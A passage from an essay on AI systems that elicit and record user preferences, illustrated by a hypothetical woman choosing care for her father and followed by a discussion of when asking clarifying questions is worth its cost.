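The system shows her both answers and asks what she had in mind. She says that when she named the price, she was thinking of what she could afford from her wages, but the money would come from her father's savings. When she chose, she was thinking of the night he lay on the floor until morning. The price question didn't specify whose money would be spent. The system corrects the wording, records the mistake and suggests waiting two days before she answers again.

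This time the system asks for the price first. Nora says somewhere between €600 and €1,000, and she can't narrow it down. At €600 she should choose the visits, and at €1,000 the care home. The system asks whether a €20 discount would settle the choice, and she says no. It could press her for a single figure, but she would probably make one up.

The system looks instead for a step that makes sense at both ends of the range. The care home offers four-week trial stays, and her father could keep his flat. He is willing to try one. The system records his preference as undecided and sets a date to return to it, so that nobody later mistakes the trial for a decision. It also says that the trial isn't neutral, because he may get used to the place.

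Finally, Nora reads in her profile that living close to her father matters a great deal to her, which the system inferred from her choice of a nearby care home. She changes "a great deal" to "somewhat" and writes that the nights matter most. When her brother asks why they are considering a care home at all, she can show him which reasons came from her, which from their father and which from the software.

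### What the rules cost

Nora's two sessions might take an hour, which is little time for a decision that could shape her father's remaining years but far too long for choosing a film. In the experiments on editing inferred preferences, a session with 20 choices took about 14 minutes for moral dilemmas and 10 for films, which is longer than most people would want to spend choosing one.

A rough test is whether a question is likely to be worth the trouble. If q is the chance that the answer will change the choice, g is how much better the new choice would be, and c is the cost of asking, the system should ask only if:

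q × g > c

Suppose a question takes a minute, which Nora values at 20 cents. If it has a 10% chance of leading her to a film she would enjoy €1 more, asking is worth 10 cents, so the system should suggest a film without asking. If it has a 1% chance of leading to care that is €2,000 better over a year, asking is worth €20, so the system should ask. Because g depends on preferences she may not have formed yet, the system can only guess it roughly from how much is at stake and how easily she could reverse the choice.

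People who are tired of answering questions give quick, round answers, and a system that treats those answers as careful ones will end up with a less accurate picture of their preferences than it had before. The checks should therefore come early and cover the attributes that could change the result. Current models already tend to ask questions when they could act, so simply telling them to be thorough will probably worsen the problem.

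Some people also don't want to examine their values. A man ordering lunch may be content with his habits, and a daughter who has just left the hospital may just want to know which care homes have a bed tonight. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a system with small, passing effects can use a simpler model of what people want. A system that helps the man order lunch would only need to let him see and correct what it has inferred.

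But a thousand recommended videos may change what someone enjoys, even if each one hardly matters, and asking people to reflect before every video would be far too tedious. The comparison with a baseline group works better here because it can detect a gradual shift without interrupting anyone. For larger decisions, people should be able to stop the questions at any time and still get an answer, with a short note on which checks the system skipped.
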